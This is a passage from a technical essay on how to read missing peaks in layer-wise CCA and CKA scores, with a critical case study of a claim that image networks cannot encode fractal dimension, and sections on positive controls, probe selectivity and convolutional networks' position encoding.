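If the data, the preprocessing and the score all pass their checks, the cause may be the network itself. Testing a second network takes little extra work and can help narrow down the cause. If it has a clear peak for the same Y on the same inputs, the feature must vary enough, and the measurement must be accurate enough, for a peak to appear. The missing peak then comes from a difference between the networks or from how the researcher prepared their activations.

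When the two networks have the same architecture, a peak in either one proves that the architecture can make the feature readable. In *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning*, Barak and Loewenstein (2024) show how little training this can take. They gave a network with random weights a puzzle of five images in which one property, such as the colour, number or size of the shapes, increased steadily. They trained it for ten steps on only those five images, then had it choose the next image from four options.

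Over the ten steps, the average correlation between the property and the units in the last five layers rose and began to increase with depth. The network chose correctly 58% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but only 34% of the time when the researchers kept those layers' weights fixed. The low correlations at the start therefore came from the weights, not the architecture.

Correlations with irrelevant properties rose as well, though less. A higher score after training doesn't by itself show that the network needed the feature.

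The claim that no network of a given kind could learn a feature is much stronger. It sometimes has a simple proof. For example, a network without nonlinear units can output only weighted sums of its inputs (plus a constant), so no amount of training will let it compute x₁x₂ from x₁ and x₂. Such a proof is rarely available for networks with nonlinear units, so the evidence has to come from trying to train them to output the feature itself.

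### What a missing peak shows after the checks

Suppose the feature varies widely, two estimates of it agree, less pooling makes no difference, and held-out CCA stays near chance at every layer for any reasonable penalty. The researcher can then conclude that, on these inputs, no weighted sum of the units in any scored layer recovers the feature well enough for the method to detect. The layers could still encode the feature in another form, such as a product of signs.

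A missing peak is stronger evidence that no layer makes the feature readable when the method rarely misses readable features. Neuroskeptic's lesson from the monkey study, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence," is right for a method that often misses what it is meant to detect, but too strong as a general rule. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that some layer makes the feature readable and that none does, and that the method produces a false peak 5% of the time. If the method detects a readable feature 90% of the time, a missing peak lowers the probability that the feature is readable from 50% to about 10%. If it detects one only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 46%.

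A well-tested missing peak is also useful to someone who plans to train a linear classifier on one of the network's layers. They know not to expect the feature from that layer and can supply the computed feature as an extra input. The missing peak is also evidence against any theory in which the network passes the feature from layer to layer in a linear form.

A nonlinear probe can further narrow down why the peak is missing. If it recovers the feature from an early layer but not from a later one, the network has either discarded the feature in between or changed it into a form that this probe can't read. Training a larger probe on more examples from the later layer can help tell these apart. If the probe succeeds at every layer while CCA stays at chance, the feature is present throughout, and the peak is missing because the network never put it into linear form.

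## A worked case: the claim that image networks cannot encode fractal dimension

El Zini and colleagues inferred from a missing peak that image networks cannot encode fractal dimension. Their paper is a good case because it gives enough numbers to check several steps, and because other researchers have trained networks to estimate fractal dimension directly.

### Fractal dimension and box counting

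A line segment consists of three copies of itself at a third of the size, and a square consists of nine. If a shape consists of N copies of itself, each scaled down by a factor r, its dimension is

D = ln N / ln(1/r).

This gives ln 3/ln 3 = 1 for the line and ln 9/ln 3 = 2 for the square. *Fractal Dimension Invariant Filtering and Its CNN-based Implementation* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the Koch curve, which is made by repeatedly replacing every segment with four segments a third as long. Its dimension is ln 4/ln 3 ≈ 1.262, between those of a line and a surface.

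Few real images contain exact copies of themselves, so researchers usually estimate D by box counting. They lay a grid of boxes over the image, count the boxes that contain part of the shape, and repeat with other box sizes. If N(ε) is the count for boxes of side ε, the estimate of D is the slope of the best-fit line for ln N(ε) against ln(1/ε).

For example, we can divide a black square of 8 × 8 pixels into quarters, erase one, and repeat this with each remaining quarter until the quarters are single pixels. The table compares this pattern with a single row of black pixels and with the full square.

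| Box side, in pixels | Boxes for the row | Boxes for the pattern | Boxes for the full square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 |
| Slope | 1 | 1.58 | 2 |

For a photograph, the points rarely lie on a perfect line, so the slope depends on which box sizes the researcher includes. It also depends on how the researcher handles shades of grey. The researcher can turn every pixel black or white, or treat brightness as height, which makes the image a surface with a dimension between 2 and 3. Girgis, Saad and Talaat (2026), in *A Study of Using Convolutional Neural Networks in Fractal Dimension Estimation*, warn that box counting can be sensitive to the choice of scales, the resolution and noise.

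*Fractal Dimension and Retinal Pathology* (2021) describes box counting as the simplest and most common method in its field, but also covers two other definitions, the information dimension and the correlation dimension, which can give lower values than box counting for the same image.

Estimates of fractal dimension can vary more between methods than between images. Delgadillo-Jimenez, Toxqui-Quitl and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning approach to fractal surfaces*, applied a neural network and four standard methods to 64 patches of a satellite image of Turin. On one patch, the five estimates ranged from 1.15 to 1.90, while box counting gave values between 1.69 and 1.89 across all 64 patches. A constant difference between methods would not affect a correlation, but the methods also ranked patches differently. Box counting gave 1.88 for one patch and 1.80 for another, while a method based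 on the variance of block averages gave 1.15 and 1.35 for the same two patches. A network could therefore encode fractal dimension as one method estimates it and score poorly against another method's estimates.

### The 2024 study

El Zini and colleagues wanted a feature that describes an image at several levels of zoom. They divided each image into windows of 2 × 2 pixels, estimated the fractal dimension in each window, and repeated this with windows 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. They then joined all the values into one vector.

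They took 150 random test images from a collection of steel photographs, some showing defects, and ran them through four well-known image classifiers: VGG19, Inception V3, ResNet152V2 and DenseNet201. At every layer, they compared the activations with the fractal vector and with five standard hand-computed features: horizontal edges, vertical edges, corners, a histogram of gradient directions, and texture statistics based on how often pairs of grey levels occur together. The table gives the highest score over all layers, with CKA first and CCA second.

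| Feature | VGG19 | Inception V3 | ResNet152V2 | DenseNet201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractal vector | 0.10, 0.08 | 0.09, 0.06 | 0.06, 0.04 | 0.09, 0.06 |
| Texture | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.67 | 0.98, 0.84 |
| Corners | 0.85, 0.71 | 0.62, 0.65 | 0.67, 0.62 | 0.72, 0.63 |
| Gradient directions | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.87, 0.51 | 1.00, 0.99 |
| Horizontal edges | 0.89, 0.51 | 0.85, 0.45 | 0.89, 0.73 | 0.91, 0.53 |
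| Vertical edges | 0.87, 0.99 | 0.81, 0.91 | 0.93, 0.59 | 0.96, 0.82 |

Reporting the maximum is a fair test of the networks, because a single layer that matched the fractal vector would have raised the score. Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations also gave at most 0.10 for the fractal vector. El Zini and colleagues report similar results on four other datasets, but the appendix they cite for these results is missing from the posted paper.

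### Scores that the described method could not produce

The reported CCA scores are lower than the method described in the paper would produce. El Zini and colleagues define a layer's activations as the outputs of all its units. Every hidden layer in the four networks has more than 1,500 outputs, and there were only 150 images, so plain CCA would give about 1 for every feature at every layer. But the table has CCA scores as low as 0.04, and in most cells CKA is higher than CCA, which would be impossible if CCA were at its maximum.

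El Zini and colleagues interpret the higher CKA scores as a sign that CKA measures more meaningful similarities. They mention in their review of earlier work that CCA stops being meaningful when a layer has more dimensions than there are examples, but they don't discuss this when they present their results.

The Pearson scores, which the paper reports as "the maximum" correlation, are also puzzlingly low. With 150 images, the largest correlation between a feature and 2,048 independent units unrelated to it would typically be about 0.3. The highest Pearson score for the fractal vector, over all layers of all four networks, was 0.10.

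The researchers must therefore have reduced the matrices or averaged some of the correlations, but the paper describes no such step, so we can't tell what the scores mean. If they kept ten principal components of each matrix and averaged the squared canonical correlations, a feature unrelated to the layer would score about 10/149 = 0.07, which is within the reported range of 0.04 to 0.08. This reduction could also have removed a fractal signal that lay on components with less variance.

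The CKA scores are more plausible, but they are reported without a chance level to compare them with. By the formula given earlier, chance CKA on 150 images is √(PR_X · PR_Y)/149, where PR is the participation ratio. If the square root is between 9 and 15, which are ordinary values for a participation ratio, an unrelated feature would score 0.06 to 0.10, the same range as in the table. El Zini and colleagues report neither the ratios nor a permutation test, so the fractal scores could be above, at or below chance.

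The paper also doesn't specify which version of CKA produced the table. It mentions both linear and RBF kernels, and sets the RBF bandwidth to an unstated fraction of the median distance between examples. With RBF kernels on both matrices and a very small bandwidth, each image resembles only itself in both, and the score approaches 1 for any feature. This possibility makes the scores of 1.00 harder to trust, though it wouldn't explain the low fractal scores. With a linear kernel, 1.00 would mean that almost all of the layer's variation followed the texture statistics, which would be surprising in a network trained to recognise objects.

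The comparison features show that the analysis could produce high scores. But they are a weak positive control for the fractal vector, because the paper doesn't state how many columns each feature had or how accurately it could be measured. A method that detects a few stable texture statistics may still miss a signal spread thinly over thousands of noisy columns.

### A feature matrix made mostly of tiny windows

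The paper does not make clear whether the researchers computed the fractal vector on the original 1,600 × 256 pixel steel images or on copies shrunk to 224 × 224 for the networks. For each case, the table gives the number of columns and the number of box sizes available if each size is double the last.

| Window side, in pixels | Box sizes available | Columns at 224 × 224 | Columns at 1,600 × 256 |
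|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12,544 | 102,400 |
| 4 | 3 | 3,136 | 25,600 |
| 8 | 4 | 784 | 6,400 |
| 16 | 5 | 196 | 1,600 |
| 32 | 6 | 49 | 400 |
| Total | | 16,709 | 136,400 |

Either way, three quarters of the columns come from 2 × 2 windows, where box counting has only two box sizes to compare. If k of the four pixels in a black-and-white window are black, the count is 1 for the two-pixel box and k for the one-pixel boxes, so the slope is log₂ k. The slope can only be 0, 1, 1.58 or 2, and it is undefined if the window is empty. Changing one pixel can move it from 0 to 1. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the researcher can't use the quality of the fit to detect a bad estimate.

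Such a value measures how full the window is, not whether the image repeats itself at different scales. Most of the vector is then closer to a shrunken copy of the image than to a description of its fractal structure.

The paper also doesn't explain how it treats shades of grey. It cites a method for greyscale textures, but describes counting the boxes "occupied by one or more pixels". Taken literally, that description would give every window of a photograph a dimension of 2, since every box contains pixels. The researchers presumably used a brightness threshold or the surface method, and the two can give different features.

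The small windows also dominate the joint vector's score. Suppose that all 16,709 columns have equal variance and are uncorrelated, and that a layer reproduces the 49 values from the 32-pixel windows exactly and contains nothing else. In a very large sample, its linear CKA with the whole vector would be √(49/16,709) = 0.05, lower than any of the four fractal scores in the study. Real windows overlap, so their values correlate and the score would be higher. But a low score for the joint vector is still poor evidence about the larger windows, where box counting works best. Scoring each window size separately would solve this problem.

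If the researchers computed the fractal vector from the original images, it describes some detail that the networks never received. El Zini and colleagues note that their fractal features don't require resizing, while the networks work on inputs of about 224 × 224 pixels. Shrinking a steel image to that size makes it about seven times narrower. A 2-pixel window in the original then covers about 0.3 pixels of the network's input, and even a 32-pixel window covers about 4.5.

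El Zini and colleagues also compared the hand-computed features with one another and found that the fractal vector had a relatively low association with the rest. Fractal dimension could be adding information that the other features lack, or most of the vector's columns could be noise. Recomputing the vector after shifting the windows by one pixel would help distinguish these explanations, since a stable measure of texture should barely change.

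### Did the networks have a reason to learn it?

El Zini and colleagues anticipate the objection that the networks may have ignored fractal features because the task didn't require them. To answer it, they trained a small network, with hidden layers of 100 and 50 units, on the fractal vector alone. They compared it with the four deep networks, which they had pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the raw images.

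| Dataset | Accuracy of the small network | Accuracy of the four deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Bright spots in seismic images | 100% | 57–63% |
| Steel defects | 74% | 54–74% |
| Potato disease | 88% | 50–55% |
| Tomato disease | 99% | 46–52% |
| Defects in textured surfaces (DAGM) | 85% | 91–97% |
| Bridge cracks | 99% | 97–98% |
| Magnetic tile defects | 99% | 93–95% |
| Industrial anomalies | 94% | 89–91% |
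| Surface defects (Kolektor) | 95% | 95–96% |
| Solar cell defects | 85% | 81–85% |

The small network beat all four deep networks on six datasets and tied with the best of them on two. The fractal vector therefore contains information that helps find defects, whether or not most of it is about fractal structure.

The largest gaps are the least convincing evidence for the claim. Both leaf-disease tasks have two classes, and the deep networks scored between 46% and 55%, which is about chance. The small network reached 99% on tomato leaves using features computed from the same photographs, so the images contained the information needed to classify them. Fine-tuning the deep networks most likely failed. On the seismic images, El Zini and colleagues themselves suggest that 70 training images were too few.

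More importantly, a feature can be useful for a task without being necessary. A network that can find cracks from edges and texture doesn't need to encode fractal dimension, even if that would also have worked. On the steel images, which supplied the 150 examples for the correlation test, the best deep network did exactly as well as the small one.

Fractal features were even less useful in the networks' original training on ImageNet, which made up most of their training. ImageNet is a general object-recognition task, and El Zini and colleagues themselves write that such tasks need colour, context and object abstraction. Their small network reached only 15% on CIFAR, a collection of small pictures of everyday objects on which the best networks reach 99%. They don't say whether the networks in the correlation test had been fine-tuned on steel images at all.

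As further evidence, El Zini and colleagues report that the small network agreed with the deep networks on at most half of the steel images, while the deep networks nearly always agreed with one another. This shows that the classifiers reached their answers differently, but not what the deep networks' layers contain.

### Networks trained to estimate fractal dimension

The direct way to test whether a network can encode fractal dimension is to train it to output that dimension. Valle, Wagemakers and Daza (2025) did this with deep convolutional networks in *Characterization of Fractal Basins Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The posted version is dated 2025, but the *International Journal of Bifurcation and Chaos* published the work in 2022, before El Zini and colleagues made their claim.

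The images came from the Duffing oscillator, a model of a driven, springy system that can settle into different motions depending on how it starts. Colouring each starting state by its final motion produces a picture whose boundaries can be fractal.

In *FGM-HD* (November 2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained a modified ResNet152, from the same family as one of the four networks in the 2024 study, to estimate fractal dimension. They used the estimates to guide an image generator towards more varied pictures. Their dataset for the estimator had 1,200 synthetic fractals, some with known dimensions and others labelled by box counting. They replaced the last two stages of ResNet152 with filters of three different sizes. The network's average error was 0.005, compared with 0.002 for box counting, but it took 0.32 seconds per image, while box counting took 4.70.

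The paper doesn't describe a separate test set, so the network may have seen some or all of these images in training. An unmodified ResNet152 had an error of 0.012. Replacing the last three stages instead of two raised the error to 0.020, which suggests the estimate needs several stages of processing.

Photographs are messier than synthetic fractals, and the best evidence from them comes from Engelmann, Villaplana-Velasco and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and efficient computation of retinal fractal dimension through deep approximation*. They trained ResNet18, a much smaller network, on 52,242 retinal photographs to predict the fractal dimension of the blood vessels, as calculated by the image-analysis program VAMPIRE. On 14,907 photographs of people who were not in the training set, the network's estimates correlated with VAMPIRE's at 0.957. After the researchers added heavy blur, noise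 and missing patches to the photographs, the correlation was still 0.88.

This network received its images at 224 × 224 pixels, so that input size doesn't rule out estimating fractal dimension from photographs. Its output is a weighted sum of the 32 units in its last hidden layer, so the CCA score between that layer and VAMPIRE's values on the test photographs must be at least 0.957. A high score is expected there because the network was built to read out the feature from that layer, but it does show that a layer of an image network can encode fractal dimension in a linearly readable form.

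Engelmann and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of VAMPIRE with another retinal program, SIVA. The two programs' fractal dimensions had an R² of only 0.14 for arteries and 0.17 for veins. A layer that matched one program's values perfectly would have a CCA score of about 0.4 with the other's. A researcher who computed the feature with the second program could easily mistake this low score for weak encoding.

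#### One value or thousands

Zhang and colleagues and Engelmann and colleagues trained networks that output a single number for the whole image, whereas El Zini and colleagues scored thousands of local values. Delgadillo-Jimenez and colleagues came somewhat closer to local estimates. They trained a network with five convolutional layers on 3,990 synthetic rough surfaces, then used it to estimate the fractal dimension of satellite photographs in patches of 128 × 128 pixels, each 4,096 times the area of a 2 × 2 window. For Turin, the network's estimates averaged 0.09 lower than those of a standard method, with 95% of the differences between −0.29 and 0.11. There is no true value for a real city, so we can't tell which method was closer.

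None of these studies trained a network to output values for windows as small as those in the 2024 study. For the smallest windows, however, we can work out suitable weights by hand. If k of the four pixels in a 2 × 2 window are black, then

log₂ k = max(0, k − 1) − 0.415 × max(0, k − 2) − 0.170 × max(0, k − 3)

for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4. For example, k = 3 gives 2 − 0.415 = 1.585. Each "max" term is what a standard unit computes from a weighted sum of the four pixels, and the next layer can combine the three terms. The first two layers of VGG19 could therefore calculate the box-counting dimension of every 2 × 2 window in a black-and-white image. This accounts for three quarters of the vector, if the researchers used a black-and-white version of the image.

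A different method works for larger neighbourhoods. In their work on fractal filtering, Xu and colleagues estimate a local dimension at each pixel by blurring the image at several scales, taking the logarithm of each result, and fitting a line. Blurring and line-fitting are both weighted sums, which convolutional layers can compute, and a few nonlinear units can approximate the logarithm. So the architecture can in principle encode local fractal dimension, although training might not find the weights to do so.

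### Which claims survive

El Zini and colleagues ask in their methods section whether networks encode fractal geometry "without explicit training", but their abstract makes the stronger claim that deep networks are "not able to extract such a feature". The evidence has to be judged separately for each.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image networks cannot learn to output one fractal dimension per image | Refuted | Engelmann and colleagues trained a network to do it, and it worked on unseen photographs |
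| Image networks cannot learn the whole vector of local values | Untested | None of these studies tried it, though suitable weights exist for 2 × 2 windows in black-and-white images |
| No layer of the four networks makes fractal dimension readable without training for it | Unproven | The scores lack a chance level, and most columns come from windows too small for box counting |
| The four networks' layers do not contain the information at all | Untested | A low CCA or CKA score can't rule out a nonlinear format, and the study used no nonlinear probe |
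| The four networks do not use fractal dimension | Untested | The researchers neither erased nor swapped any activations |
| The fractal vector scored much lower than five other features on 150 steel images | Stands | The numbers support it, but only for a scoring procedure that the paper doesn't fully describe |

The trained networks disprove the broad claim that image networks cannot encode fractal dimension, but they don't settle the narrower question in the methods section. A network that can learn fractal dimension when trained on it may still not learn it when trained to name objects, so El Zini and colleagues could be right on the narrower question.

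This would be easy to check. The steel dataset has about 5,000 images, enough to compare one fractal dimension per image with up to 99 principal components of each layer at 50 examples per column. If held-out CCA still stayed at chance in all four networks, that would be much better evidence that fractal dimension isn't linearly readable from their layers on steel images.

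## What it takes to show that a network cannot encode a feature

Even if held-out CCA stayed at chance in all four networks on 5,000 steel images, this result would not show that image networks cannot encode fractal dimension. This table lists five negative claims from weakest to strongest, ending with "cannot".

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| This score found no match | A curve below the chance threshold, with its detection limit | An error in the analysis |
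| The feature is not linearly readable in this network | Held-out CCA or ridge regression at chance in every layer, on a large sample | One weighted sum that predicts the feature on new inputs |
| Stronger probes do not recover it | Failed nonlinear probes of several sizes, which succeed on a positive control | One probe that succeeds and passes its controls |
| Networks do not learn it under this training | The same result in many networks with different starting weights | One such network with a readable trace |
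| This architecture cannot learn it | A proof | One network of this design that outputs the feature |

Failed probes can't prove that a layer lacks a feature, because a stronger probe might succeed. But if two inputs have different feature values and identical activations in a layer, that layer does not fully determine the feature. In the toy network, unit A outputs 0 for both −1 and −2, although their m² values are 1 and 4. Unit A still carries some information about m², since an output of 2 means that m² is 4.

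### Positive controls and the detection limit

A positive control runs the same analysis on a layer known to contain the feature, to check whether the method would have found it. The layer can come from a network trained to output the feature, which tests the whole procedure, including alignment and pooling. The researcher can also add the feature to the recorded activations at several known strengths to find the detection limit, which is the lowest strength at which the score clears the threshold.

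Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated directions of variance 1, none of them related to the feature. The researcher adds the feature along a new direction with variance v. In a large sample,

linear CKA = v / √(v² + 100).

If the threshold is 0.2, the feature needs a variance of 0.2 × √(100/(1 − 0.2²)) = 2.04, which is 2.0% of the layer's total. CCA is 1 at any strength, because the new direction contains only the feature. The last column of the next table shows a harder case, where the researcher adds the feature to an existing direction and the variance already there acts as noise.

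| Variance of the added feature | Share of the layer's variance | Linear CKA, new direction | CCA, new direction | CCA, existing direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.04% | 0.004 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.05 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.10 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2.04 | 2.0% | 0.20 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 4.8% | 0.45 | 1 | 0.91 |

Even with this noise, CCA reaches 0.2 at about a fiftieth of the variance that CKA needs. The limit also depends on the layer, so the researcher has to find it separately for each one. If a layer has one direction of variance 100 and nine of variance 1, CKA reaches 0.2 when the feature's variance is 20.4, or 16% of the total.

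Medical laboratories do the same with blank and spiked samples. For a tuberculosis test, *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* reports 120 measurements of sputum without the target molecule and 120 of sputum extracts with a little of it added. The average blank reading plus 1.645 standard deviations gives a threshold that about 5% of blanks exceed. Adding another 1.645 standard deviations, this time of the weak samples, gives a level at which the test misses about 5% of them. For a score curve, shuffled data are the blanks:

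1. Find the chance threshold with the permutation test.
2. Shuffle the feature across the inputs and scale it to variance 1. Call the result s.
3. Add s to the layer along a random direction w of length 1, which gives X + √v · swᵀ.
4. Score the new matrix against s.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 200 times at each of several strengths. The detection limit is the smallest v at which the score clears the threshold in 95% of trials.

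Adding a shuffled copy is better than adding the real feature, which may already be in the layer and could strengthen or cancel the added trace. To test a nonlinear probe, the researcher can hide s in two extra units, one holding a random sign r and the other holding the product rs. Neither unit correlates with s, but multiplying them recovers it.

Similarity scores can be insensitive on real data. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) tested how well representational similarity analysis, a relative of CKA, detects the properties of everyday objects. The detection rate dropped sharply for low-variance properties such as "fluffy/soft", but stayed high for a method that isolated each property before testing it. In *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024), CKA detected a change in ResNet-18, an image network, only after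 99% of the principal components were removed, close to the 97% that Ding and colleagues found for BERT.

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?*, the EEG study described earlier, is a good example of how to report failures. It lists the 98 of 945 combinations in which a feature missed the preset criterion for being readable. The feature that failed most consistently was an approximation of the signal's fractal dimension, which also triggered a low-variance warning on four of the five datasets. The paper keeps this feature in the results and marks it with a star, so readers can see that the failures may be due to the data instead of the networks.

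### Four training tests

If the scores show no peak and the detection limit is low, the researcher can try to train something to output the feature. Each test in the table allows more freedom in training than the one before.

| Test | What the researcher trains | What success shows | Why it may fail anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A weighted sum of one layer's units | The feature is readable there | The feature has a nonlinear format |
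| Nonlinear probe | A small network on top of one layer | The feature is present there, if the probe passes its controls | The probe is too small, or has too few examples |
| Fine-tuning | All the weights, starting from the trained ones | The architecture can compute the feature | The starting weights or settings are unsuitable |
| Training from scratch | All the weights, starting from random ones | The architecture can learn the feature without other training | There is too little data, or the settings are unsuitable |

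Success in the last two tests refutes the claim that the network cannot encode the feature, because that claim covers every possible setting of the weights and one working network is enough to disprove it. An example is the ResNet152 that Valle and colleagues trained from random weights, which had a typical error of 0.012 on 1,102 fractal images that were not in its training data. Success does not show that the original network encoded the feature, because training has changed the weights.

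A failed run covers only one set of starting weights, one dataset and one choice of settings. If the network fits the training examples but not new ones, more data may help. If it can't fit even the training examples, the cause may be the optimiser, a mistake in the code or a limit of the architecture. Successfully training the same network on another feature of similar difficulty would make a mistake in the code less likely.

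Repeated failures to find a feature support a claim about the training method, but a strong claim needs many networks. If ten networks with different starting weights all lack a readable trace of the feature, the method could still produce one in up to 26% of runs, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26). Lowering that bound below 5% takes 59 networks, all without a trace.

### Keeping a strong probe from learning the feature by itself

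As noted earlier, a nonlinear probe may succeed by computing the feature itself instead of finding it in the layer.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

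| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 21 on the control task, so memorising words could account for much of its accuracy. Using fewer hidden units, fewer training examples or a penalty on large weights made probes more selective, but dropout, the usual remedy, did not do so reliably.

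Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). On an untrained version of the network, the probe was almost as accurate as on the second layer, at 96.3%, but its selectivity was only 20.6 points. From accuracy alone, a researcher might have concluded that training added almost nothing to the second layer.

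Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to choosing probes this way. If the aim is to estimate how much information a layer holds, any probe gives only a lower bound:

information about the feature ≥ H(Y) − (the probe's average error in bits),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the feature before seeing the activations. The best probe gives the tightest bound, so they see no reason to handicap it. They also point out that a lookup table would be the ideal probe for the control task, and ask why memorisation should count against a probe when it is part of knowing a language.

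A high score on a control task may not always come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe with 74% accuracy on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper's explanation is that the activations may themselves hold the information needed for the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids having to choose a probe size by counting how many bits it takes to transmit the labels using the activations. A probe that has to memorise labels then gets a worse score.

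Pimentel and colleagues' advice seems right for a claim that a network cannot encode a feature, because the researcher should use the probe most likely to find that feature. If a strong probe succeeds, anyone who wants to use that success against the claim needs controls.

Their results also show that strong probes can miss information. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. In Basque, the best probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech, while the best probe on fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, left 0.29. BERT's activations almost certainly determine the word, and the word determines its fastText vector, so the activations can't contain less information about part of speech than the vector does. The BERT probe, trained on about 73,000 words, failed to extract all the information in the activations.

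*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) applied a sequence of decoders to language models doing simple tasks, such as naming the opposite of a word. In ten combinations of model and task, adding a direction to the activations produced correct answers, although the answer could not be decoded from any earlier layer with the model's own output layer. A nonlinear probe recovered it in five of the ten. The other five don't prove that a hidden format exists, since the model may not compute the answer until the direction is added. Six apparent successes at naming the colours of objects also failed the control task, because the probes had relied on some colours being more common than others.

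A control for a computed feature has to match the shortcut a probe could use. If the same 40 singers appear in the training and test recordings, a probe could identify each singer and predict their usual pitch. Giving each singer a random pitch would reveal this shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to steps in a language model's reasoning, where success depends partly on how early a step comes. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 of the main probes beat the second control, so position alone does not explain their performance.

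### What a proof of inability looks like

A proof that a network cannot encode a feature has to cover every possible setting of the weights. One way to do this is to find a relation between the network's outputs that holds for every setting, and then show that the feature violates it.

BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that process an image in patches at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. Suppose a network of this kind computes one number for each patch and outputs the average, and each image contains two dots at fixed places more than 33 pixels apart. Let a be 1 if the first dot is white and −1 if it is black, and let b be the same for the second dot. The feature is again the product ab.

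1. No patch contains both dots, so each patch's number depends on a, on b or on neither.
2. The output therefore has the form F(a, b) = g(a) + h(b), whatever the weights.
3. It follows that F(1, 1) + F(−1, −1) = F(1, −1) + F(−1, 1), because both sides equal g(1) + g(−1) + h(1) + h(−1).
4. If the output were ab, the left side would be 2 and the right side −2. No weights can achieve this.

A threshold on the output doesn't help. To classify all four cases correctly, the left side would have to be greater than twice the threshold and the right side less than twice the threshold.

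The proof holds only under its stated conditions. A network with a few nonlinear units after the average could compute ab by the absolute-value method described earlier. The proof also covers only the network's output. The grid of patch values before averaging may contain both colours, so a nonlinear probe on the whole grid could recover the feature.

Experiments can suggest such a limit without proving it. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, placed small photographs on a black background. A BagNet limited to 33-pixel patches classified the photographs almost as well as ResNet-50 (82.7% against 83.1%), but was much worse at marking which pixels belonged to the photographs, with an average overlap of 30% against 70%. The narrow view probably explains the gap, but different training might have reduced it.

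### How convolutional networks encode absolute position

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so many researchers assumed that it could not encode where in the image something was. This seems easy to prove by supposing that each layer's grid wraps around, so that the left edge continues from the right. In a single-color image, every position then has the same surroundings and therefore the same activations, so the network cannot output a map in which each pixel's value is its distance from the left edge.

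The argument is valid, but most image networks don't wrap around. They surround each grid with zeros, a method called zero padding. The table shows what this does to a row of seven ones when each layer replaces every number with the sum of itself and its two neighbours.

| | Wrapped | Zero padding |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Layer 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
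| Layer 2 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 |
| Layer 3 | 27, 27, 27, 27, 27, 27, 27 | 13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22, 13 |

By layer 3, each value indicates the distance to the nearest edge. A filter with unequal weights on its two sides could also distinguish left from right.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested for position information in networks trained only to classify photographs. They kept the networks' weights fixed and trained a single convolutional layer, without padding, to turn the activations into a left-to-right position map. The target map was the same for every image, so the image's content did not help predict it.

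| Input to the probe | Correlation with the true map |
|---|---|
| Pixels only | 0.01 |
| VGG16 | 0.74 |
| VGG16 without its padding | 0.38 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.93 |

On plain black images, which have no content to help, the correlation was 0.99 for ResNet-152 and 0 for pixels alone. In VGG16, the correlation rose from 0.10 at the first of five stages to 0.66 at the last, as expected if the signal spreads inwards from the edges.

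The experiment also shows why a strong probe needs a control. A probe with a wider filter raised the VGG16 result to 0.83 but reached only 0.06 on pixels, so the position information wasn't coming from the probe. When Islam, Jia and Bruce gave the original probe two pixels of zero padding, it reached 0.40 on pixels alone, which means it could produce part of the feature without the network.

The drop to 0.38 is harder to interpret, because VGG16 had learned its weights with padding, and removing the padding may disturb other features too. The 2021 study avoided this problem by training a small network from scratch with each type of padding. The correlation was 0.41 with zeros, 0.30 with wrapping and 0.20 with no padding.

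The result for wrapping is consistent with the proof. Islam, Kowal and colleagues suggest that the opposite edges of a photograph rarely match, so wrapping creates a visible seam at the border. The proof still holds for a plain image, which has no seam, but not for a collection of photographs in which the seam is always in the same place.

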